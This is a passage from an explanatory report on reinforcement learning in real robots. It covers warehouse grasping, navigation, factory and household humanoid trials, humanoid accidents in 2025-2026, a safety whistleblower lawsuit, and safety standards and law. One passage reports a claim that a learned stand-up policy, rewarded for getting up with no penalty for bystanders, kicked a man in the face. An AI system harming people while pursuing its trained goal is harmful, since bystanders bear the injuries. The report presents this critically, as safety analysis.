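$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ P(\text{object lifted} \mid \text{image},\, a)$$

The reward is 1 if the robot lifts the object and 0 if it doesn't, and the attempt then ends. With no later steps, the value of a grasp is its chance of success, so training amounts to teaching a network to classify recorded grasps as successes or failures. This is reinforcement learning in its simplest form, because the robot learns from its own trials but never has to accept a worse position now for a better result later.

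A conventional program usually plans the arm's movement, so the network can choose a bad place to grip but can't make the arm swing wildly. Tang and colleagues, citing the companies' own material, report that Covariant and Ambi Robotics appear to have deployed similar systems for order fulfilment. Methods that steer the hand continuously, as Google's QT-Opt did, had not reached the same level of real-world success by 2024.

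Mistakes are also usually recoverable in this job, because an item the robot fails to lift usually stays in the bin, where the robot can try again or leave it for a person. If the robot lifts 95 per cent of items on each try and misses are independent, only one item in 400 remains after two tries. In practice, misses are not independent, because a bag that is too slippery to lift on the first try may well slip again on the second.

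### Why learned navigation has spread less

Conventional software guides a hospital's linen-delivery robot using a map, a program that locates the robot on it, a planner for the whole route and another that avoids obstacles over the next few metres. Tang and colleagues found that most commercial systems still relied on this design because learned navigation offered weaker safety assurances, was harder to interpret and worked less well in new places.

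Early research gave companies little reason to replace conventional navigation software with learned policies. Many of these policies turned laser readings directly into wheel commands, and their designers either did not compare them with conventional software or found that they performed no better. Later comparisons favoured learned policies among dense obstacles and in narrow passages, but these comparisons were mostly made in limited real-world settings. Policies that navigate from camera images have scored almost perfectly in realistic simulators, but some performed poorly in real buildings because the images looked different from the simulated ones.

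Replacing a working planner with a learned policy also makes failures harder to investigate. When a conventional robot hits a door, an engineer can check whether the door was missing from the map or the planner cut the corner too closely. A network that maps laser readings to wheel speeds has no intermediate steps like these to inspect. Learning offered a larger benefit for walking robots, because engineers found it hard to write a good strategy for a greasy floor.

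Combining learned policies with conventional programs has worked better. Some researchers let a policy choose which part of a building to explore next, while conventional programs handle mapping and path planning. Others use a policy only to plan the next few metres. In both cases, the rest of the software keeps its usual checks.

### Cars and balloons

Safety is a more serious problem for road vehicles. Tang and colleagues found only a few real-world successes in driving. In one, Kendall and colleagues trained a car to follow a lane by rewarding it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. The driver's decisions about when to intervene therefore served as both a safeguard and the training signal.

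In the largest test, Jang and colleagues ran a learned cruise-control policy in 100 cars to smooth stop-and-go traffic, in which one driver's braking makes the next brake harder. Their software kept the policy's output within hand-set thresholds, a basic safety filter. This protects the car from extreme commands, but a moderate speed can still be wrong if traffic has stopped ahead, so the thresholds have to take account of the situation. Tang and colleagues consider the design a pragmatic way to add learning to a vehicle. The field test reached level 3 but did not show that a learned policy could take over the rest of the driving.

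Loon's balloons are an older example of a learned policy controlling a fleet. Loon, an Alphabet company, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no propellers, so they rose or sank to find winds blowing in a useful direction. In 2020, Bellemare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a policy trained in simulation kept balloons near their target better than Loon's previous algorithm, including in a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific. Alphabet announced in January 2021 that it would close Loon because the business was not viable.

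Balloon control suited reinforcement learning unusually well. Incomplete wind forecasts make planning difficult, and a poor decision usually only leaves the balloon out of position for a while, with nobody nearby who could be hurt.

The policies for Loon, the 100 cars, warehouse grasping and Spot each make one kind of decision that is hard to program, and conventional software handles much of the rest. This division also limits the effects of a bad decision. ANYmal's policy has a broader job, because the research versions command every joint, but it still has the narrow goal of moving the body as directed without falling.

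### Assembly and factory trials

Most factory robots do not learn. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, but that count covers all industrial robots, not just those with recent AI models. Where a factory can arrange its parts precisely, a programmed arm is hard to outperform. According to R&D World, the Japanese manufacturer FANUC has run a factory since 2001 in which robots build other robots, unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time.

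Programmed assembly is expensive to set up and can fail when a part is slightly out of place. Reinforcement learning can help by adding small corrections to a planned movement, much as EXPO-FT corrects a large model's actions. For example, the planned movement brings a plug to the socket, and the policy learns the adjustments needed to insert it. Tang and colleagues cite one comparison in which learned policies handled disturbances better than solutions from the firms that professionally set up factory robots. But most such research starts with the part already in the gripper, and in 2024 the method was not widely used in industry. Training has since become faster in the practice sessions on network cables and computer parts, but researchers supervised those sessions.

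Humanoid robots are meant for jobs too varied for a programmed arm. The companies involved reported the results below, except for the seat-belt timing, which People's Daily reports without giving a source.

| Trial | Reported result | Who reported it | How the skill was trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMND 01 at Siemens, Erlangen | 60 container moves an hour, over eight hours, above 90% success | Siemens and Humanoid | Reinforcement learning used, skill not stated |
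| Aitu robots in garment factories | 97% success at separating fabric | Aitu | Not stated |
| PIABOT G2 in an electronics factory | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error | PIABOT Robotics | Not stated |
| PIABOT G2 on seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds a cycle, against about 18 for a worker | Not stated | Not stated |
| Figure 02 at BMW, Spartanburg (2025) | Over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours | BMW | Not stated |
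| Figure robots in 30 homes | 56% of trials completed | Figure | Pretraining on human behaviour, other methods not stated |

HMND 01, made by the British company Humanoid, has a human-like upper body on wheels. In a trial at Siemens' electronics factory, it picked up containers, carried them and set them down for workers. SA Instrumentation & Control's *Bringing physical AI to the factory floor by deploying humanoids* (2026), a text supplied by Siemens, reports that the trial met all its targets. Siemens also sells the software that connected the robot to the factory, so it has an interest in the outcome.

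Verdict reports that the developers trained the robot's actions by reinforcement learning in Nvidia's Isaac Lab simulator. It does not specify whether those actions included grasping, driving or keeping the arms steady, and some of the skills may have come from imitation.

If the 60 moves an hour include failures, a 90 per cent success rate means one failure every ten minutes on average. Even Spot's older controller went hundreds of hours between falls. A dropped container and a fallen robot are not equivalent, but the difference in failure rates helps to explain why companies sell walking robots but are still piloting robots that handle goods.

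Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric and position them for sewing. The 97 per cent success rate applies to one product category and one type of fabric, and the company says over 98 per cent of the resulting sewing met its quality standards. If the second figure covers only successfully separated pieces, about 95 per cent of attempts end in acceptable work. In a Xinhua news agency report republished by People's Daily, Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, said the robots perform individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people.

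The seat-belt result seems clearer because the robot can be compared with a worker. At 12.9 seconds a cycle, the robot would complete about 40 per cent more cycles an hour than a worker taking 18 seconds. But "as little as" indicates the fastest cycle, not the average, and a robot that stops to wait for help could lose the whole advantage.

The Figure 02 robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant during a ten-month pilot, moving about 72 parts an hour. BMW had added safety barriers and partitions, so the pilot does not show that the robot could work safely among people. The results also leave out how often someone had to correct a part or restart the robot.

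Robots gather experience slowly for skills that engineers can't simulate well. A training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi has 40 robots and expects to provide just over 90 hours of effective training a day once fully operational. At that rate, it would need about nine days to match the experience that Rudin and colleagues' simulated ANYmal robots gathered in under 20 minutes. Each hour at the centre is more useful for learning to handle fabric, though, because the data come from physical objects.

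### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's household results, published in September 2026, are more informative than most demonstrations because the robots had not trained in the test homes. They had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version without pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of data on human behaviour.

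Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so the comparison is good evidence that the human data helped. It also suggests that imitation contributed a lot. Salvador does not report whether Figure used reinforcement learning for any part of the system, so these trials can't count as a reinforcement learning success.

The uncertainty in the 56 per cent success rate depends on the number of trials, which Salvador does not give. If each robot had attempted all three tasks once in each home, there would have been 90 trials, and the true rate could plausibly be from 45 to 65 per cent. Even if a robot had exactly a 56 per cent chance of success at each of three chores, it would finish all three only about 18 per cent of the time. Figure itself cautions that general-purpose humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

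Some companies plan to have people help remotely when a robot's policy is not reliable enough. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid that will arrive with basic autonomy. Owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This may well be more useful than an unsupervised robot that fails half the time, but a chore completed with remote help is weak evidence of how well the policy works on its own.

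### Reading a company's figures

In a pilot, the companies choose the task and the site, and often decide when to stop recording results, so the trial shows what the robot can do under those conditions. Production is a harder test because customers keep paying only if the robot is worth its cost after the engineers have left. ANYmal's monthly inspections are therefore better evidence of practical value than a single good shift, even without a reported failure rate.

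A throughput figure should also be reported with the amount of human help the robot received. If each of the six possible failures an hour at Erlangen took a worker three minutes to fix, the robot would take up 18 minutes of their time every hour. Neither account of the trial reports how many people supervised the robot, or whether "autonomous" excluded attempts in which someone stepped in. Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, but that estimate also depends on how much supervision the company included.

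A published success rate may or may not count second tries. If a robot succeeds on 90 per cent of first tries and can always try once more with the same chance of success, it completes 99 per cent of its moves, and a person would have to help with about five in a shift of 480. If the 90 per cent already includes second tries, a person would have to help with about 48. A customer would therefore learn more from the number of times per shift that someone had to help.

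Some failures are also more serious than others. The 3 per cent of fabric separations that fail could leave two pieces stuck together, which wastes a few seconds, or tear the material. None of the accounts in the table of trials breaks failures down by type or reports whether anyone was hurt or anything was damaged. That omission isn't evidence that accidents happened, but the success rates can't rule them out.

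Comparisons between rival models need similar care. RLWRLD, a robotics company, claims that its RLDX-1 model succeeds at 86.8 per cent of humanoid manipulation tasks, compared with about 40 per cent for models from Physical Intelligence and Nvidia. R&D World points out that the tests used the same kind of humanoid that RLDX-1 was partly trained on, which probably gave it an advantage. At RLWRLD's event, Nvidia's Amit Goel said that topping a benchmark was "necessary but not sufficient" for production.

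A customer's name on a slide is even weaker evidence of deployment. RLWRLD presented ten large companies on a slide as partners in collecting data. R&D World looked for confirmation from the partners and found that only CJ Logistics and Lotte Hotel had publicly described a relationship with a defined scope. Lotte's staff wear body cameras while they fold napkins and polish glasses, so that RLWRLD can train on human examples, and the hotel aims to use robots behind the scenes in 2029. BMW was also on the slide, but the humanoid pilots it has disclosed use robots from Figure and Hexagon Robotics.

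## Physical hazards, accidents and safety rules

Companies rarely mention injuries when they describe their pilot projects and products, so most evidence of humanoids hurting people comes from news reports and bystanders' videos. Most reported injuries happened at public shows, where the audience stood within reach of the robot. Factories have kept people and powerful machines apart for decades, under rules based on a few physical hazards.

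### Impact, crushing and falls

A robot most often hurts people by hitting them. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, treats the body as a spring and estimates the peak force of a collision as

$$F = v\sqrt{k\,\mu}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the collision, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, $m_H$ its mass and $m_R$ the moving mass of the robot. For an adult's chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms, and permits a brief force of 280 newtons. An arm with a moving mass of five kilograms reaches that force at 0.84 metres per second. The specification permits no impacts to the face or skull, so designers have to prevent them.

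Crushing happens when the robot traps someone against a wall or a table. The force limit for the chest in this case is only 140 newtons, because the force lasts. Moving slowly doesn't help much, since a slow motor can press as hard as a fast one. Cutting the power may not free the person either. Many arms have brakes that lock when the power fails, which stops the arm from dropping but also keeps it pressed against the person.

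When a robot falls, its whole weight comes down. The Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid common at shows, weighs about 35 kilograms, so a fall that lowers its centre of mass by 60 centimetres releases about 200 joules. By comparison, the five-kilogram arm that just reaches the chest limit carries less than two joules.

### Why a balancing robot has no simple emergency stop

Safety engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brings it to rest but leaves the power on. An arm bolted to the floor stays upright after any of them.

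A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. If it topples like a rigid, uniform rod of height $L$, its lean $\theta$ grows according to

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{3g}{2L}\sin\theta$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A robot 1.3 metres tall that is already leaning by five degrees hits the floor in about 1.1 seconds, and sooner if its knees fold. Its head can land on anyone within 1.3 metres.

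A category 2 stop keeps the robot standing only if its balance controller works. In many humanoids that controller is a learned policy, and a fault in it may be why someone pressed the stop button. A category 1 stop could have the robot kneel before it loses power. This is probably the best of the three stop categories, but it still requires a working controller and a second or two without another fault.

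Falling is less of a problem for four-legged robots than for two-legged ones. They can stand still with their weight well inside the area between their feet, or lie down, and they have a shorter distance to fall. They lose most of this advantage on stairs, where a robot like the 32-kilogram ANYmal could land on someone below.

### Teaching a robot to fall

Some falls are unavoidable, so several groups have trained humanoids to fall with less damage. The main aim is to make the impact last longer, which reduces the force. A 35-kilogram body that hits the floor at 3 metres per second and stops in a hundredth of a second exerts an average force of about 10,500 newtons. If stopping takes a tenth of a second, the average force is about 1,050 newtons.

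*SafeFall* (2025) describes a system of two networks, tested on a real G1. One network monitors the robot's movement and predicts when it can no longer avoid falling. The other, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, stays inactive until then and controls the robot as it falls. The policy's reward covers both the force of the impact and damage to the robot's parts. In the tests, the robot fell backward, fell sideways, fell forward off a step, and tripped over a rope while running at 3 metres per second.

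If the first network hands over too early, it turns a stumble into a fall, and if it hands over too late, the second network has no time to turn the body.

Human falls are not an ideal model for humanoid robots. A falling person protects the head and may sacrifice an arm, but *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a robot has no soft tissue and doesn't heal. A broken wrist, like a broken knee, can put it out of service. The researchers therefore let the policy explore many ways of falling and learn which did the least damage to that particular robot.

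*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines padding with training in how to fall. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable way to fall, so the researchers trained the robot to imitate demonstrated movements. It learned to turn so that padded parts landed first and to absorb energy with its knees and arms. It then fell repeatedly without structural damage.

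These projects mainly protect the robot. A policy rewarded for landing the robot on its padded shoulder will turn it that way even if a child is standing there. Designers could add a penalty for hitting people, but the robot would then have to track them while falling. Padding seems to protect bystanders more dependably, because it softens the blow whichever way the robot turns.

### Accidents in 2025 and 2026

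Humanoid robots reached the public quickly. Analysts estimate there were about 15,000 installations worldwide in 2025, more than 85 per cent of them in China, according to SOL's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026). Many of the robots perform at shopping malls, parks and museums.

The worst injury in these reports happened at a science museum in Xiangyang on 12 November 2025. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that a staff member was operating a robot by remote control when it moved forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum blamed the operator, a contractor's employee, for misjudging the safe distance.

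In the Yangcheng Evening News report *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), local authorities gave the same cause and said staff were rehearsing a show that had not yet opened to the public. The contractor, which identified the robot as a Unitree model, settled with the family in August 2026. The China Newsweek article *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reports that the operator was still in training and that the family had repeatedly asked for proof of qualifications but received none.

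On 3 February 2026, a humanoid robot collided with an elderly spectator in a Chengdu shopping mall. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the robot left its planned path and that the spectator had soft-tissue injuries. Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* cites witnesses who said the spectator had been trying to get out of the way. Why the robot left its path is unknown.

Later that month, a G1 that had fallen over kicked a man in the nose while trying to get up, and he bled heavily. Futurism quotes Eren Chen, who says he works for Booster Robotics, blaming reinforcement learning that trains the robot "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". This is plausible, since a reward for getting up with no penalty for hitting bystanders would train this behaviour. But it is one man's claim about another company's robot, and the cause remains unproven.

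A robot's arm hit a boy in the face during a dance in Shaanxi on 21 March. The robot was performing in a cordoned-off area, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026), but the boy was still within its reach. The cause is unknown.

In Urumqi on 1 June, a G1 performing martial arts kicked a boy in the abdomen, but he was not seriously hurt. Red Uno's *Robot patea por accidente a un niño durante un espectáculo* (2026) reports that an operator was controlling the robot remotely as it went through programmed movements, and that there were no barriers. The cause of the accident is unknown. The park suspended the show, and the boy's mother filed a complaint.

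Several other incidents hurt nobody but show how difficult it can be to control these machines:

- In December 2025, a G1 kicked an engineer during a test in which it copied a person's movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) classes this as a hazard, because no injury was reported. The exact cause is unknown.
- In August 2026, a robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell onto its back and thrashed its limbs, reportedly after losing its remote connection. Staff struggled to switch it off, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*. If the report is right, a lost connection started the trouble, but it doesn't explain the thrashing.
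- A robot kicked the remote control out of its operator's hands in a demonstration described in Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China*. He retrieved it and regained control. Nobody has announced a cause.
- On 22 October 2026, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg when it stumbled during a side flip, as Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* reports. The hardware broke, but the reason for the stumble is unknown.

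In a widely shared case from March 2026, a woman in her seventies went to hospital in Macau after a humanoid robot frightened her in the street, but police told a news agency that the robot had never touched her, SOL reports.

Only in the Xiangyang case did authorities name a cause, which was the operator. It is not known whether a learned policy was at fault in the other cases. The operator and a learned policy can also both contribute. An operator may press the button for a kick, and a learned policy may then carry it out while keeping the robot balanced. If that policy receives only joint angles and body tilt, it performs the same kick whether or not a child is in the way.

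These reports aren't enough to calculate an accident rate, because nobody publishes the total hours that humanoids spend near the public, and a dramatic video is more likely to reach the news than a minor injury.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he alleges the company dismissed several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. He says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report, adds that Figure fired him in September, days after what his lawyers call his most direct and documented complaints.

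Gruendel also alleges that Figure showed a product safety plan to two investors and then drastically changed it in the same month that it closed the funding round. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that he warned this could look like fraud. Investors had valued the company at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit, according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025).

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and disputed his allegations. Gruendel has asked for a jury trial. The reports date from the first days of the case, so they contain only the two sides' claims.

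It would not be surprising if the robot could fracture a skull, as alleged, because many factory arms could too. Factories put those arms behind fences, but Figure is developing robots for homes. The allegation about the safety plan therefore matters more, because other protections would have to replace the fence. Measurements of the robot's peak impact force, and of what it does after an emergency stop, would be better evidence than either side's statements.

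### How industrial safety works

Engineers begin with a risk assessment, listing what people will do near the machine, including foreseeable misuse. For each hazard, they estimate how severe an injury could be, how often people come near and whether they could get out of the way. They first try to remove the hazard by design, for instance with a weaker motor. Then they add guards and automatic stops, and they rely on warnings and training only for the risk that remains. The show in Xiangyang depended almost entirely on the last of these measures, through the judgment of an operator who was still learning.

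The simplest guard is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when it opens. Where a fence would get in the way, a scanner can watch the floor and stop the robot when someone comes too close. The scanner has to react while the person is still at a distance of at least

$$S = v_H\,(t_r + t_s) + v_R\,t_r + d_s$$

Here $v_H$ and $v_R$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the system's reaction time, $t_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop and $d_s$ is the distance it covers while stopping. For example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm needs 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop, $S$ is about 0.9 metres, before any allowance for measurement errors.

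For a humanoid that falls when it loses power, the stopping time is the 1.1 seconds of the fall and the stopping distance is its height of 1.3 metres. The required distance between the robot and people is then about 3.3 metres. An audience standing in a circle around the robot would have to leave a space more than six metres across, far more than the shows in the videos allowed.

People can work closer to a robot if it moves slowly and pushes weakly enough to meet the limits on contact force. Engineers then measure the force with the actual tool fitted, because a screwdriver concentrates force on a much smaller area than a rounded gripper does.

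The circuits that stop the robot or limit its speed must themselves be reliable. A common requirement, called performance level d, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers meet it by building the safety circuit from simple parts with known failure rates and duplicating it, so that one fault doesn't disable the stop. Showing the same reliability through trial runs alone would take about three million hours without a failure, by the rule of three. A test fleet like Boston Dynamics', which walks 2,000 hours a week, would need 29 years.

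No one can calculate such a rate for a learned policy, because it has no parts list to work from. Designers usually leave the policy out of the calculation by making the scanner and the stop circuit work regardless of what the policy commands. The mathematical safety filters described earlier follow the same principle, but they need accurate measurements and reliable hardware before they can count as a safety function of this kind.

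### Standards for robots that balance

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the danger also depends on the tool, the task and the site (ISO, 2025). This part does not apply to places open to the public, such as museums and shopping malls. The second part covers the finished installation and now includes the force limits from ISO/TS 15066.

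Existing safety standards do not fully cover balancing robots, even in factories. In a proposal for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It was a working draft in June 2025 and had become a committee draft by June 2026, so it still needs further ISO votes before publication. It covers robots with any number of legs, wheels and arms, but only in industrial environments. A parallel project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. The European draft does not cover loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids.

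*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards. It also found that the key standards lag behind the technology.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in safety functions. It offers guidance, so nobody can certify a product against it. It sorts AI by the job it does. A network that decides when to stop the robot is part of the safety function and needs the strongest evidence. A network that only steers the arm needs less if the robot has a separate stop circuit, though its errors may still trigger that circuit more often. The report also considers how far existing methods can check the technology, and discusses measures such as supervision by a conventional program for networks they can't check adequately.

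A humanoid's balance policy is hard to classify under this scheme. It resembles an ordinary control program, but it also keeps a 35-kilogram robot from falling on people nearby. If the robot has to stay standing during an emergency stop, the policy becomes part of the emergency stop system.

### Laws in Europe, the United States and China

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must have an outside body assess any safety component that uses machine learning, has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensures a safety function. If such a system is built into a machine, the outside body must assess only that system.

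The Regulation also forbids the controls of a machine with self-evolving behaviour from making it act outside its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions, keep the data for a year, and correct the machine at any time.

How this affects learned policies depends on two questions of interpretation. The first is whether a network with fixed weights is "self-evolving". ANYmal's walking policy learns in simulation and doesn't change while the robot is working, so on the most natural reading it is not self-evolving, even though it was produced by machine learning. A policy that keeps learning in a customer's kitchen clearly is. The second question is whether the policy ensures a safety function. A manufacturer can argue that a laundry-folding policy does not if separate circuits limit the arm's force and speed. This argument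 is much weaker for a policy that keeps a humanoid from falling on people.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act classed an AI safety component in machinery as high-risk if the law covering the machine required outside assessment. The Act attached duties such as risk management and human oversight to high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies about 18 months earlier, whether a robot's AI requirements from August 2028 come directly from the Act or through the Regulation.

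The United States relies mostly on voluntary standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious hazards. The voluntary standard R15.08 applies to industrial mobile robots, and its three parts cover the robot, the complete system and the user's responsibilities. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the third part dates from 2026. Neither the general duty nor R15.08 was written for dancing robots.

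In China, where most of the accidents happened, organisers of robot shows have no common safety standard. Huang Nan, who manages an amusement park with its own robots, told 中国新闻周刊 that operators don't know what would count as compliance. His park trains all its staff, has a separate safety attendant at every show and clears people away before the robots make large movements. He said such precautions depend entirely on each operator's conscience. He also said falling prices have brought in people who think owning a robot is enough to make money.

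### How far outside limits can replace a safe policy

Many safety engineers would say that the policy's behaviour is secondary, because even a badly trained policy that ruins the product can't hurt anyone if a fence keeps people out of the robot's reach. The accidents in Xiangyang, Chengdu, Shaanxi and Urumqi support this view. Whatever their technical causes, a barrier a few metres from the robot would have prevented the injuries. It would also have cost far less than retraining a policy, and an inspector could have checked its position with a tape measure.

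Household robots are difficult to make safe because they have to work within reach of people. When a robot hands someone a kitchen knife, the part of the blade that touches the skin may have an area of only one square millimetre. A force of 10 newtons then produces a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, about nine times the limit of 110 for a face. The force is well below the 65 newtons permitted for pressing against a face, so a force limit alone would not stop the robot. A knife that slips from a gripper at table height reaches the floor in less than half a second, and an emergency stop cannot keep it from falling. A cup of hot coffee can spill even when the robot moves within every speed limit.

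This objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to every dangerous object. Designers can change the task instead of trusting the policy. They can give the robot a cup with a lid, let it serve only lukewarm drinks, or have it put the knife on the table and back away before the person picks it up. A temperature sensor that keeps the gripper from lifting a hot cup works independently of the policy, just as a light curtain does. The European draft for balancing robots takes this approach furthest by excluding dangerous loads from its scope.

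Stopping does not make a robot safe in every task. When a robot is helping a frail person out of bed, letting go may cause a fall and holding on may crush an arm. The policy has to respond correctly when the person's weight shifts, and a simple outside program can't tell a helpful pull from a harmful one. Outside limits can prevent the most violent errors in this kind of work, but the remaining risk depends on how good the policy is.

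Designers should first use independent limits for everything that a simple sensor can measure, then change the tasks that those limits don't make safe. If a hazard still depends on the policy, they have to treat the policy as a safety function and collect the evidence that a safety function requires, which would be a great deal. For example, if robots in 1,000 homes each carried 20 hot drinks a day and spilled one in 10,000 on somebody, they would cause about 730 scalds a year. To show by trials that the rate was below one in a million, a company would need about three million drinks without a scald, and it would have to restart the count after any substantial retraining of the policy.
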